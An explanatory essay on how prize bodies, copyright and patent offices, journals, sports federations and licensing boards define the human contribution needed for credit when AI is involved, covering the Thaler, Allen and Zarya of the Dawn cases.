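# How institutions define human authorship and agency when they exclude AI contributions

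## What eligibility rules are for and the questions they answer

An eligibility rule determines who or what can receive a prize, a right, a credit, a sporting result or a licence. For a long time, these rules did not need to specify that the recipient must be human, because only people wrote songs, filed patents or signed off the plans for a bridge. That changed with generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Award bodies, copyright and patent offices, scientific journals, sports federations and licensing boards now have to state what a person must have done for a work, a result or a decision to count as that person's own.

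If a person writes a song's words and melody and an AI system generates its lead vocal, the Recording Academy's *69th GRAMMY Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026) allow the song to compete for a songwriting Grammy but not in the performance categories. The Australian Recording Industry Association, or ARIA (2026), would bar the same recording from its charts and awards. Under the principles in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the writer would own the copyright in the words and melody, but nobody would own copyright in the vocal.

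A very similar song exists. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, reported that an Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", made with AI-generated vocals and drums, had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20. It reached number two in May and was still fourth on 25 August, the day ARIA announced its rule.

Cases of this kind were scarce until recently. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), a public webinar transcript, Robert Kasunic, the Office's director of registration policy, put the number of claims known to involve generative AI at under 100. *US Copyright Office on AI* (Lord, 2025), an interview with two of the Office's lawyers, reports that it had registered more than a thousand works with disclosed AI material by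 April 2025. The volume is far larger in music. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), a statement from the record industry's worldwide trade body and its partners, cites the streaming service Deezer's figure that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of all new music arriving on its platform in April 2026.

### What each institution confers and protects

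The institutions reach different answers about the same song largely because they hand out different things. An award body is protecting the honour of its prize, which is worth having only while people believe that the winner did what the prize is for. Music charts work in a similar way, at least in the eyes of those who run them. When IFPI (2026) published its principles for charts, its chief executive, Victoria Oakley, said that charts "celebrate human artistry and endeavour".

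Copyright and patent offices administer exclusive rights, which let the holder stop other people from copying a work or making an invention. In the United States, copyright arises automatically once an author fixes a work in tangible form. The Copyright Office examines and registers claims, and registration, among other things, lets an owner enforce the right in court. The usual justification for exclusive rights is that people create more if they can profit from what they create. Patents are also justified by disclosure, since the inventor has to publish how the invention works. An exclusive right binds everybody, whereas a prize mostly affects the other entrants, so the public loses out if an exclusive right is granted for nothing in return.

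Whether AI-generated material deserves such a right therefore depends partly on how protection would affect incentives, an empirical question on which people who wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office disagreed. Some argued that protection would lead to more works. Others feared that a flood of machine output would give human creators less reason to create. The Office decided that nobody had made the case for new protection. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, said in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would "undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright".

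A journal gives scholarly credit by putting a name on the byline. Credit matters to careers, but the journal's main interest is a reliable record, so readers need to know who vouches for a finding and who will correct it if it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a policy of the publisher Longwoods adapted from the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, ties authorship to responsibility for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

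Sports federations confer results such as wins, rankings and records. They protect the fairness of the contest because a result compares competitors, and the comparison loses its meaning if one of them had help the others didn't have. A chess program on an ordinary phone plays better than the world champion, so a game in which one player consults it shows very little about either player.

Licensing boards give engineers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals permission to practise, and their purpose is to protect the public's safety. A prize, byline or medal concerns finished work, while a licence covers decisions the holder has yet to make, for clients who often cannot judge the quality of the advice they pay for. Those decisions can cause harm that a board cannot undo, such as a collapsed roof, whereas a wrongly awarded prize can be withdrawn. A board therefore has more reason to care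 whether a qualified person exercised judgement over a drawing than who produced its first draft.

Institutions state these purposes or imply them in their rules, but they sometimes have others too. Annabelle Herd, who runs ARIA, argued that a chart which rewarded unlicensed AI music would undermine the recordings the association represents, a concern about members' income as much as about artistry. Of the six conditions in IFPI's principles for charts, only one concerns how much of the recording humans made. A track sung entirely by a human could still fail any of the others, which cover whether the AI service was authorised, whether somebody manipulated the streaming counts, whether the recording complies with the law and with the service's terms, and whether listeners were told.

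### The four parts of an eligibility rule

An eligibility rule has four parts, and it helps to keep them separate:

1. Who may be named. The naming rule restricts what kind of being can appear as author, inventor, winner or licence holder. In the Grammy rules it is the sentence that admits "only human creators".
2. What that person must have done. This is the contribution test, and most of the disagreement between institutions lies here.
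3. How the contribution is shown. Usually the person signs a declaration. An institution may also call for process evidence, meaning drafts, version histories, prompt logs or testimony about how the work came about, or run the work through an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether AI produced it.
4. What happens in a dispute. Somebody has to decide, on some body of evidence, and the loser forfeits something. ARIA, for example, can strike a recording from past charts and ask for a number-one award back, and the artist can contest the decision with evidence.

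A naming rule is weak on its own, because anyone can satisfy it by typing a human name into a form. The Copyright Office once registered a comic book on the basis of such a name, and reopened the file only after the applicant announced on social media that an AI system had made the artwork. A demanding contribution test also does little good if nobody checks whether applicants meet it. The strictness of a rule therefore depends on all four parts together, and an institution that has a mild test but investigates claims may exclude more AI-generated work than one that has a severe test but only asks applicants to tick a box.

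The table compares the six kinds of institution. The copyright row follows United States practice. Many other countries have no registration system, so the question first comes up in court there.

| Institution | What it confers | Contribution test | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award bodies | A prize | A meaningful human share, more than de minimis (so minor that the rule disregards it) | Entrant's declaration, with further questions if doubts arise |
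| Copyright offices | Exclusive right over a work's expression | Creative control: the person determined the expressive elements, not only the idea | Disclosure on the registration form |
| Patent offices | Exclusive right over an invention | Conception: the person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention | Inventor's signed oath or declaration |
| Journals | Scholarly credit | A real contribution, plus accountability for the work | Authors' statements at submission |
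| Sports federations | A sporting result | Unaided performance: the competitor made the decisions and movements of play | Equipment rules, officials on the spot, review afterwards |
| Licensing boards | Permission to practise | In engineering, responsible charge: the licensed person directed the work and made its professional decisions | Signature and seal, with an investigation if someone complains |

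### AI-assisted and AI-generated

Nearly all of these tests distinguish between AI that helps a person and AI that takes the person's place. AI-generated material is text, images, sound, code or other output whose particular form an AI system produced. AI-assisted work is work in which a person used AI but which an institution still treats as that person's own. An AI-assisted work can contain AI-generated material. For example, a novel with a few AI-generated paragraphs might count as AI-assisted at one institution and fail at another, because each institution judges the work as a whole.

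In 1965 the Register of Copyrights, Abraham Kaminstein, was already considering works made with computers. He thought the crucial question was whether a person had essentially authored the work, using the computer only as "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship. The Copyright Office still uses this distinction.

There is little dispute about the two ends of the scale. About half of the more than 10,000 comments in the Office's inquiry addressed whether copyright can cover AI output, and the vast majority of those commenters agreed that it cannot cover material generated wholly by AI. BMI (2025), which collects royalties for songwriters, announced jointly with its counterparts ASCAP and SOCAN that all three would register partly AI-generated compositions and refuse entirely AI-generated ones. At the other end, Paul,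 Weiss's *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the European Commission's guidelines on labelling AI content treat grammar and spelling checks as mere assistance. Under the same guidelines, publishers need not label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility, but correcting the spelling does not count as review.

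The hard cases are works that mix human and AI contributions, and the Copyright Office's 2023 webinar offers several invented examples. A publisher who uses AI to check spelling, number pages and build a table of contents has nothing to disclose. Neither does a novelist who asks an AI system for character names, plot points and sample dialogue to get past writer's block, then writes the whole book herself. A children's author who gets stuck on his rhymes and six or seven times takes two lines from an AI system can register the text without those lines. A writer who revises AI-drafted passages can claim the revisions but must disclaim the parts he left unchanged. A woman who writes a memoir in Japanese and has AI translate it into English can register the Japanese version but not the English one.

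Copyright officials treat translation as a larger contribution than suggesting a plot point, because copyright protects expression, and a translator chooses every word while a plot point is only an idea. A patent office has reason to rank ideas above translation. Machine translation of a patent application leaves the invention unchanged, but if an AI system came up with the inventive idea, the human may have nothing to claim. A journal editor will mostly want to know whether someone competent has checked the text, however it was produced. These institutions can't all mark their cut-offs on a single scale running from spelling correction through translation, brainstorming and rewriting to full drafting, because they disagree about the order of the steps as well as about where to stop.

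Even within one institution, the boundary is not sharply defined. Applicants to the Copyright Office can decide what to disclose by asking whether the AI-generated part would be copyrightable if a human had made it. If a person draws a car and a deer and AI adds the forest behind them, the forest would be copyrightable, so the applicant should disclose it. If AI only turns the background from green to blue, the applicant has nothing to disclose. Kasunic said that no line separates the two categories, and the Office acknowledged in its 2025 report that "few bright-line rules are possible".

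An institution also can't settle the matter by listing forbidden tools. The Office holds that the distinction depends on how someone uses a system, not on the system's characteristics. Its example in Lord's interview is a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, whose health has left him with limited speech. A production team used AI to reshape another singer's vocal track into Travis's voice, and the Office registered the recording as an assistive use. It is less clear which of the music industry's AI labels would apply. Under the definitions ARIA has adopted, a lead vocal "generated by AI" makes a track AI-generated, while an AI-assisted track needs a human lead vocal. A human sang the lead vocal on this recording, but AI changed it into another person's voice.

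It also matters whether an institution can divide a work. The Copyright Office can register the text of a picture book without the illustrations, and the Recording Academy can judge a song's writing apart from its performance. A chart must accept or reject the whole track. The industry's AI labels also apply to whole tracks, and for now they cover only the sound recording, so a song with AI-written words and a human singer could reach listeners with no AI label.

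An outright ban on AI would be simpler to state, but it would unintentionally exclude many people. Alexis Weaver, a composer who lectures at the Sydney Conservatorium and welcomed ARIA's rule, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that it can be "quite hard to avoid AI tools in the current landscape".

### AI agents and their operators

In all the examples so far, a person asks for something, looks at it and decides whether to keep it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it to work. European Union law has a related term, "deployer", for whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. The children's author saw each pair of rhyming lines before it went into his book, but an operator who tells an agent to write, illustrate and submit a children's book may see none of the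 intermediate choices, and possibly not even the finished book.

An AI agent's autonomy is a matter of degree. An operator can approve every step, which makes the agent close to an ordinary tool, or give one instruction and come back a week later. Agents add to the older problem of authorship because they produce work and also send messages, file forms and spend money. Those actions affect other people whether or not the operator can claim any authorship in the result.

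The European Commission's guidelines partly address this. According to Paul, Weiss, they require an AI agent that deals with people to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Outsiders can then learn whom the agent represents, but not whether that person did any of the work. An operator who could never pass a contribution test may still be the only human who can answer for what the agent did.

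## Why an AI system cannot be named as author, inventor or winner

Almost every institution that has considered the question refuses to name an AI system as author, inventor or winner, but for different reasons. Courts point to statutes that assume a human author or inventor. Journals want an author who can take responsibility for the paper. Award bodies say their prizes are meant to honour people. These reasons may not be permanent, since a legislature can rewrite a statute, an AI system's operator might agree to take responsibility for its papers, and an award body can redefine its prize.

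Much of the case law comes from cases brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who has asked patent and copyright offices and courts in several countries to recognise AI systems he built as authors or inventors.

### Copyright and the word "author"

Thaler's system, the Creativity Machine, generated a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register the copyright, listing the machine as author and himself as owner, and wrote that a machine had created the picture autonomously. The U.S. Copyright Office refused because no human had made it. Thaler sued and lost, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

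The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so the court worked out what the rest of the Act assumes about authors:

1. Ownership. The copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. A machine can't.
2. Term. Protection normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Where the Act uses a fixed period instead (95 years from publication or 120 from creation), the court read it as an approximation of a human lifespan.
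3. Inheritance. Authors who sign away a copyright can later reclaim it, and at their death this right passes to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
4. Signature. An owner transfers a copyright by signing a document, and a machine has neither a signature nor the legal capacity to give one.
5. Nationality and domicile. The Act protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality or domicile. Machines have neither.
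6. Intent. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into a single work, and the court said that machines "do not intend anything".
7. Machines as tools. Wherever the Act mentions machines, they are things that people own, maintain and repair.

Most of these points are weak on their own, as the D.C. Circuit largely conceded. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted books although the law barred them from owning the copyright, which weakens the ownership point in particular. The court therefore relied on the text as a whole. If "author" could mean a machine, the Act's provisions on an author's widow, nationality and state of mind would have to apply to machines.

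The court also noted that the Copyright Office had required a human author since at least 1973, and that the commission Congress set up in 1974 to study computers and copyright concluded that a computer, like a camera or typewriter, was an "inert instrument". Courts generally infer that Congress uses a word in its settled sense. The commission also thought that a computer could do only what a person directed it to do, which describes an AI agent in 2026 poorly. That does little to weaken the court's argument, since the question was what Congress meant in 1976, but it is a reason for Congress to revisit the law.

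### Companies as authors, and Thaler's other arguments

Thaler's best objection is that companies can already be authors. Under the American rule on works made for hire, an employer is "considered the author" of what its employees create in their jobs, so a film studio can be the author of a screenplay its employees wrote. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a summary by the group behind his cases, argues that the law has therefore accepted non-human authors for more than a century.

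The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress had written "considered the author", not "is the author". On this reading, a human being creates the work and the law instantly passes the authorship to the employer. This depends heavily on one word, and "considered" could also mean "treated as, for every purpose". The trial judge gave a stronger answer, that the provision allocates a right that already exists. It determines who owns the screenplay once there is a screenplay capable of copyright, but not whether a work can qualify when no person wrote it.

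Thaler also tried to use the work-made-for-hire provision himself, arguing that the Creativity Machine was his employee. The appeals court replied that a work made for hire must still be an original work of authorship, so a human must have created it. The Copyright Office's Review Board had pointed out that Thaler and the machine had no contract.

Thaler argued that refusing copyright protection discourages people from building and using creative AI. The court replied that machines don't respond to economic incentives, which is true but doesn't address his concern about the people behind them. Its better reply was that those people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI assistance. The judges said it is for Congress to decide whether that is enough incentive.

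In court, Thaler claimed that he was the author because he had built the machine and directed it. The judges did not consider this argument, holding that he had given it up by repeatedly telling the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. They also left open whether the Constitution, which lets Congress grant rights to "Authors", requires those authors to be human. Congress could extend copyright to machine-made works with an ordinary copyright statute if only the 1976 Act requires human authors, but not if the Constitution does too.

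### What the Supreme Court's refusal means

Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" can be copyrighted. The government initially chose not to respond, the Court then requested a response, and on 2 March 2026 the Court denied the petition, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page.

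The Supreme Court declined to hear the case without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Bomboy, who edits the National Constitution Center's blog, also wrote that the Court had agreed with the government and the appeals court, but an unexplained denial doesn't show that. It leaves the ruling below in place without endorsing it and sets no precedent for other courts. The government had argued that the case raised only the narrow question of whether a machine can be an author, which would be a reason to decline it whatever the justices thought of the answer. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

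The Supreme Court probably won't take another case on this question unless appeals courts disagree about it, and they don't yet. The appeals court in Chicago has held that authors must be human, and the one in San Francisco came close to saying so when it ruled that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself.

### Inventors

American judges had an easier question to decide under patent law. In 2019, Thaler filed two applications, for a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container", and listed an AI system called DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science") as the sole inventor. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, rejected them in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

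Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention. In a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a law ordinarily means a human being. Congress's dictionary of statutory terms lists companies "as well as individuals", which implies that companies are not individuals. The Patent Act refers to an individual as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, and Thaler had to submit that statement on DABUS's behalf. The Federal Circuit found no ambiguity and saw no need to consider history or purpose, though the copyright judges later did.

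Thaler pointed out that elsewhere the Act refers to "whoever" invents, a broader word. The judges replied that "whoever" still has to meet the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. He couldn't draw an analogy with companies, because a company can't be an inventor either. In the United States an employee invents and then transfers the rights to the employer. Thaler imitated this transfer too, by filing a document that purported to assign him DABUS's rights.

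The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023 in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trademarks*. The British statute defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". The five justices agreed that the inventor must be a natural person, and a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, *Patent applications must identify human inventors*, adds that a company does not qualify. Owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to the patents either. According to the court's press summary, the patent office was right to treat the applications as withdrawn once the sixteen-month deadline had passed. An article on Mondaq, *UK Supreme Court rules artificial intelligence is not eligible for patent inventorship*, describes the outcome as consistent with DABUS decisions in Germany, Australia and the United States.

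The judges in these cases mostly did not ask whether Thaler's machines worked alone. The American patent office didn't dispute his statement that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) explains that Lord Kitchin thought the British office had been right to take Thaler's account at face value, whereas Australia's High Court had approached it differently. Thaler built DABUS and presumably decided which of its outputs were worth a patent application. Another applicant might have called that inventing. So the rulings show what happens when an applicant insists that no human invented anything, which few applicants have a reason to do.

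The exception is South Africa, which granted a DABUS patent in 2021. Thaler cited the grant to the American judges, who replied that South Africa's patent office had not been interpreting the US statute. The grant is also weak evidence for his position because the office checked the form of applications but not their substance, so it made no reasoned decision that a machine can invent.

### Britain's computer-generated works

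British copyright law comes closer to what Thaler wanted. Since 1988, it has protected literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates with no human author. Protection lasts 50 years from creation. The minister responsible for the bill called it the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, though it also covered works such as weather maps.

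UK law still doesn't name the machine as author. It deems the author to be the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For a general-purpose AI system, this is usually whoever typed the prompt, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That person therefore has to do almost none of what an author would normally have to do. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions.

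It is unclear whether the British provision on machine-made works has any effect. It covers only original works, and British courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, showing that person's creative choices. A work without a human author can hardly meet that test. The government doubts that a court would read the provision as meaningless, but it can't say what an original machine-made work would be, because the courts have barely considered the question.

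Britain has had a provision protecting computer-generated works for almost four decades, which in effect tests Thaler's claim that protection encourages investment in creative AI. The UK Government found minimal evidence that anyone uses the provision, and noted that the United States and China both attract more AI investment without an equivalent. I would not rely heavily on the comparison, since investment depends on many other things.

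Among the online respondents who answered the question, 78% opposed keeping the protection, although creative-industry replies dominated the consultation and many of them followed template letters. OpenAI's response is more telling, because AI companies might be expected to defend the provision. The company said that removal would not affect it, since it claims no copyright in its models' output. However, 41% of those who answered a question about their own organisation expected some harm from removal.

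In March 2026 the government proposed to abolish the protection and keep copyright for AI-assisted works. It seems not to have done so yet. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote in the letter *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026) that ministers had still to set out what regulatory action they would take in this area. Even after abolition, a recording of an AI-generated song would be protected, because British law protects sound recordings, including recordings of birdsong, whether or not anyone was creative.

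### Accountability and AI scholars

Journals, which have no statute to interpret, exclude AI systems as authors because software can't take responsibility for a paper. Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) note in *Project Rachel* that under most publishers' policies an AI system may assist but cannot be an author, even if it does 99% of the work.

These three researchers gave an AI system a scholarly identity anyway, to see what would happen. They invented Rachel So, whose name is an anagram of "e-scholar", and set up a Google Scholar profile for her. A literature-synthesis tool wrote her first papers, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 wrote the later ones. The researchers chose subjects such as AI authorship and publishing ethics because mistakes there were unlikely to hurt anyone. Journals and preprint servers would not have accepted an AI author, so the researchers put the papers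 on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar found them.

Rachel So published more than ten papers between March and October 2025. In August, a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university cited one of them, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript. The researchers declined. Each paper described its author as an "AI scientist", but the Google Scholar profile did not, and the researchers doubt that the student or the editor knew that So was an AI.

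This is weak evidence that scholars will accept an AI author, since no journal published her work and only one student thesis cited it. It is better evidence that nobody checks who an author is, because the editor's invitation went to a plausible name with a list of publications. The project's own report follows the usual convention. Claude drafted parts of it, but the three humans are its only authors and take full responsibility for it.

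Two of them, Vidal and Monperrus (2026), then proposed a remedy in *AICID*. It is an identifier for AI scientists modelled on ORCID, which gives human researchers a permanent number. An AICID record would state the underlying model, its version and the date of creation. It would also have to link to the ORCID of at least one human operator, so a journal would know whom to ask if a paper turned out to contain fabricated data. Vidal and Monperrus don't take a side on whether AI systems should be authors, but they argue that a publisher needs the identifier to enforce either policy.

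AICID was still an alpha prototype in July 2026. Publishers can filter papers by identifier only if operators declare one, and an operator who wants to pass off AI-generated papers as human work would not register. But if a named human answers for everything an AI author publishes, journals can no longer cite accountability as their reason for not listing the AI system beside that person. A journal could reply that vouching for a paper requires understanding it, and that the operator may not understand it.

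The Agents4Science conference, which researchers at Stanford University organised in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by asking for papers with an AI system as first author. It also used AI systems as reviewers. A conference set up as an experiment can do this without much risk to anyone, but that doesn't show whether a medical journal could.

### The purpose of a prize

Award bodies have the simplest reason for excluding AI and the least need to defend it. A prize honours somebody for an achievement and encourages others to try, and neither purpose makes much sense for a machine. Because the Recording Academy decides what a Grammy is for, it can limit the award to "only human creators" without relying on a definition of "author" or on anyone's ability to correct errors.

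Some people would say that a prize for the best song should go to the best song, whoever or whatever wrote it. An organiser who agreed could open the competition to AI systems without changing anyone's legal rights, so disputes over whether AI can win a prize are unlikely to lead to lawsuits like Thaler's.

### How much a human must do

These rulings do not settle how much a person who uses AI must contribute. The D.C. Circuit said its rule requires only that the author be human, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", and called disputes about the amount of AI involvement "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case. The Federal Circuit likewise said it was not deciding whether inventions made with AI assistance can be patented. In Britain, Lord Kitchin set aside the broader question of whether advances made by autonomous machines should be patentable, according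 to NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023).

A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page predicts that the human-author requirement will have little practical effect, because applicants can nominally list the person who used the AI system as the author. Thaler could have tried this on his first form. But the Copyright Office can still refuse an application that names a human, as it did when Jason Allen listed himself as the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he developed with more than 600 prompts to the image generator Midjourney. Allen sued in 2024, and the Artificial Inventor Project lists briefs from both sides up to February 2026. The two sides disagree about whether writing the prompts made him the author of the picture.

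## Copyright offices: control over the expression

Jason Allen's claim to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* depends on a long-standing rule that copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint an elephant at sunset, but each painter's copyright covers only her own version, with the pose, colours and trees she chose. This leaves subjects, plots and styles free for anyone to use. It also means that whoever thought of a picture isn't necessarily its author. The U.S. Supreme Court has described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

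A collector who commissions a painting of an elephant at sunset supplies the idea and the painter supplies the expression, so the painter is the author. A person who types the same request into an image generator is in the collector's position, but there is no painter. Nobody owns the expression unless that person determined it, which is what the U.S. Copyright Office means by creative control.

A person can be an author without doing the work by hand. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on a case in which a man had a printer assemble a set of maps following his detailed instructions. The court accepted him as the author because the printer had not changed the substance of what he wanted. In another case, a woman told programmers what tasks some software should perform, and the court held that she was not an author. Unlike the mapmaker, she had left most of the creative decisions to the people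 who carried out her instructions.

### Why prompts alone are not enough

In its January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. To show why, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with added instructions about weather, lighting and composition. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. It filled in the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt did not specify, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

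The Office's test is about control, and a user who can repeat a result has not necessarily chosen it. Midjourney and some other systems let a user fix the "seed", the number that starts the generating process, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time. Fixing the seed can give the user the same cat twice, but it does not let her decide what the cat looks like. Some systems also rewrite a prompt before acting on it, which makes the link between the user's words and the picture less direct.

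The Office also gives no credit for the effort a user puts into prompting. In *Feist*, a 1991 dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court decided that hard work does not earn copyright without some originality. The Office compares repeated prompting to re-rolling dice. In its view, more prompting gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over what is in them, and choosing one picture from a set is not authorship either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that a person who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds exactly that, does not become its painter.

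Other commenters disagreed. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, also law professors, argued that someone should count as the author of an AI system's output if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own original conception. A publishers' association compared a user who keeps prompting until the picture is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas.

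I find the Office's position convincing for short prompts and less so for very long ones. The line between an idea and its expression is a matter of degree, and the Office accepts that a detailed prompt can contain expression and even be copyrightable as a text. But it argues that the user still doesn't control what the system does with the prompt. This argument is strongest when a text prompt produces a picture, because no description settles everything a picture shows. It is weaker when someone types four finished paragraphs and asks for light polishing, because much of the expression in the result is then plainly the user's. The Office would protect that expression, but it would treat the paragraphs as the user's own material and not as a prompt.

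The conclusion also depends on current technology. The Office said that it might decide differently if prompts came to control the expressive elements, and that more automatic rewriting of prompts would strengthen its present view. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the Allen litigation, expressly leaves aside the models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. A user who tells such a model to move the lamp to the left and make the coat green, and gets precisely that, has a stronger claim than Allen, though the Office has not yet said how much stronger.

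### Three ways to protect part of the work

A person who uses AI can still own the human part of the result. The Office recognises three routes to this ownership, and an applicant can combine them.

1. Human expression that is visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing out of it by hand, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems all survived. The Office registered the picture, *Rose Enigma*, in March 2023, but only for the human drawing that remained perceptible in it. The realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows belong to nobody.
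2. Creative selection and arrangement. Someone who chooses a number of AI-generated pictures and sets them out with text can own the arrangement, much as the editor of an anthology can own the choice and order of poems. Two or three elements are generally too few.
3. Creative modification. A person who alters AI output by hand can own the alterations if they are original enough. The Office also mentions tools that let a user mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part. These can give control over where individual elements go, which a prompt for the whole picture does not.

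The first route does not cover every AI image based on a human work. In December 2023 the Office's Review Board refused to register *Suryast*, for which the applicant had given an AI system his own photograph and asked for it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Like *Rose Enigma*, *Suryast* began with a human work, but the photograph was not clearly visible in the result.

All three routes leave some material free to copy. If a person holds copyright only in the arrangement of a picture book, others may print one of its AI-generated illustrations on a mug. This matters less in a large work. A film with AI-generated special effects is still protected as a film, although the effects on their own are not.

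### Disclosing and disclaiming

Applicants for copyright registration must disclose any AI-generated part of a work that is more than de minimis, exclude it from the claim and briefly describe what the human author contributed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a phrase such as "new artwork" can be enough for this description. Applicants need not list the tools they used or calculate what percentage of the work is AI-generated.

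The duty predates AI. A publisher who adds an introduction to an old novel has to exclude the novel from the claim, and application forms had a space for stating what was new as early as 1909. The Copyright Act lets the head of the Office ask for any information that bears on the existence or ownership of the copyright. The Office has good reason to ask because courts presume that the facts on a registration certificate are correct. If a certificate covered a whole picture, its owner could begin a lawsuit presumed to own even the parts that no human made.

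Enforcement depends heavily on applicants' honesty, since the Office examines about half a million applications a year and usually can't tell from a picture how someone made it. If an applicant hides AI material, the Office can cancel the registration. A court can also invalidate a registration if the claimant knowingly left out somebody else's contribution.

### Three registrations

The Office reopened its registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Its author, Kashtanova, had made the pictures in Midjourney by trial and error, with what they described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and words, but not the pictures themselves. The Office also accepted that edits to individual pictures could count as human authorship.

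One prompt in the *Zarya* file was for a hologram of a curly-haired, elderly white woman named Raya inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The Office pointed out that the woman in the resulting picture is not elderly and that the room is a generic science-fiction interior. Midjourney also determined what the viewscreen looked like and what it displayed.

Allen fared worse with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. His September 2022 application did not mention AI, but the picture had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair and the press had reported how he made it. When the examiner asked questions, Allen said that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, picked one picture from the results, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it with two AI tools. He described his prompts in general terms but would not hand them over, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick.

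The examiner saw "new creative authorship" in the final picture and offered to register Allen's own contribution if he excluded the part Midjourney had generated. Allen declined. In December 2022 the Office refused to register the whole picture as his, and it confirmed the refusal in June and September 2023. The Office says he could probably have registered the picture with a disclaimer, although the refusal is often reported as a ruling that the picture cannot be copyrighted.

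Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* without drawing anything. He generated a first picture, then used inpainting about 35 times, each time marking a region for the AI system to fill in again. The Office initially refused the application, then accepted it on 30 January 2025 after seeing a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

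Keirsey's 35 rounds of inpainting succeeded where Allen's 624 rounds of prompting failed because Keirsey kept what he liked and decided where the next element should go. Although each round produced something he had not drawn, his choices accumulated in one picture. The U.S. Copyright Office says there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts had any influence on how Midjourney handled the 624th. Allen also used a feature that produces variations on a chosen picture, which carries its composition forward, but Midjourney had generated that composition.

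Keirsey's right is thin as well. It covers a pattern of parts, and each part on its own is free for anyone to take.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, described imagining women in Victorian dresses and space helmets who perform opera in front of a large circular window. He said he studied how Midjourney responded to each word and its position in the prompt, and estimated that generating and reviewing the pictures took 114 hours. He also complained that others were copying the picture and that someone was selling it on Etsy.

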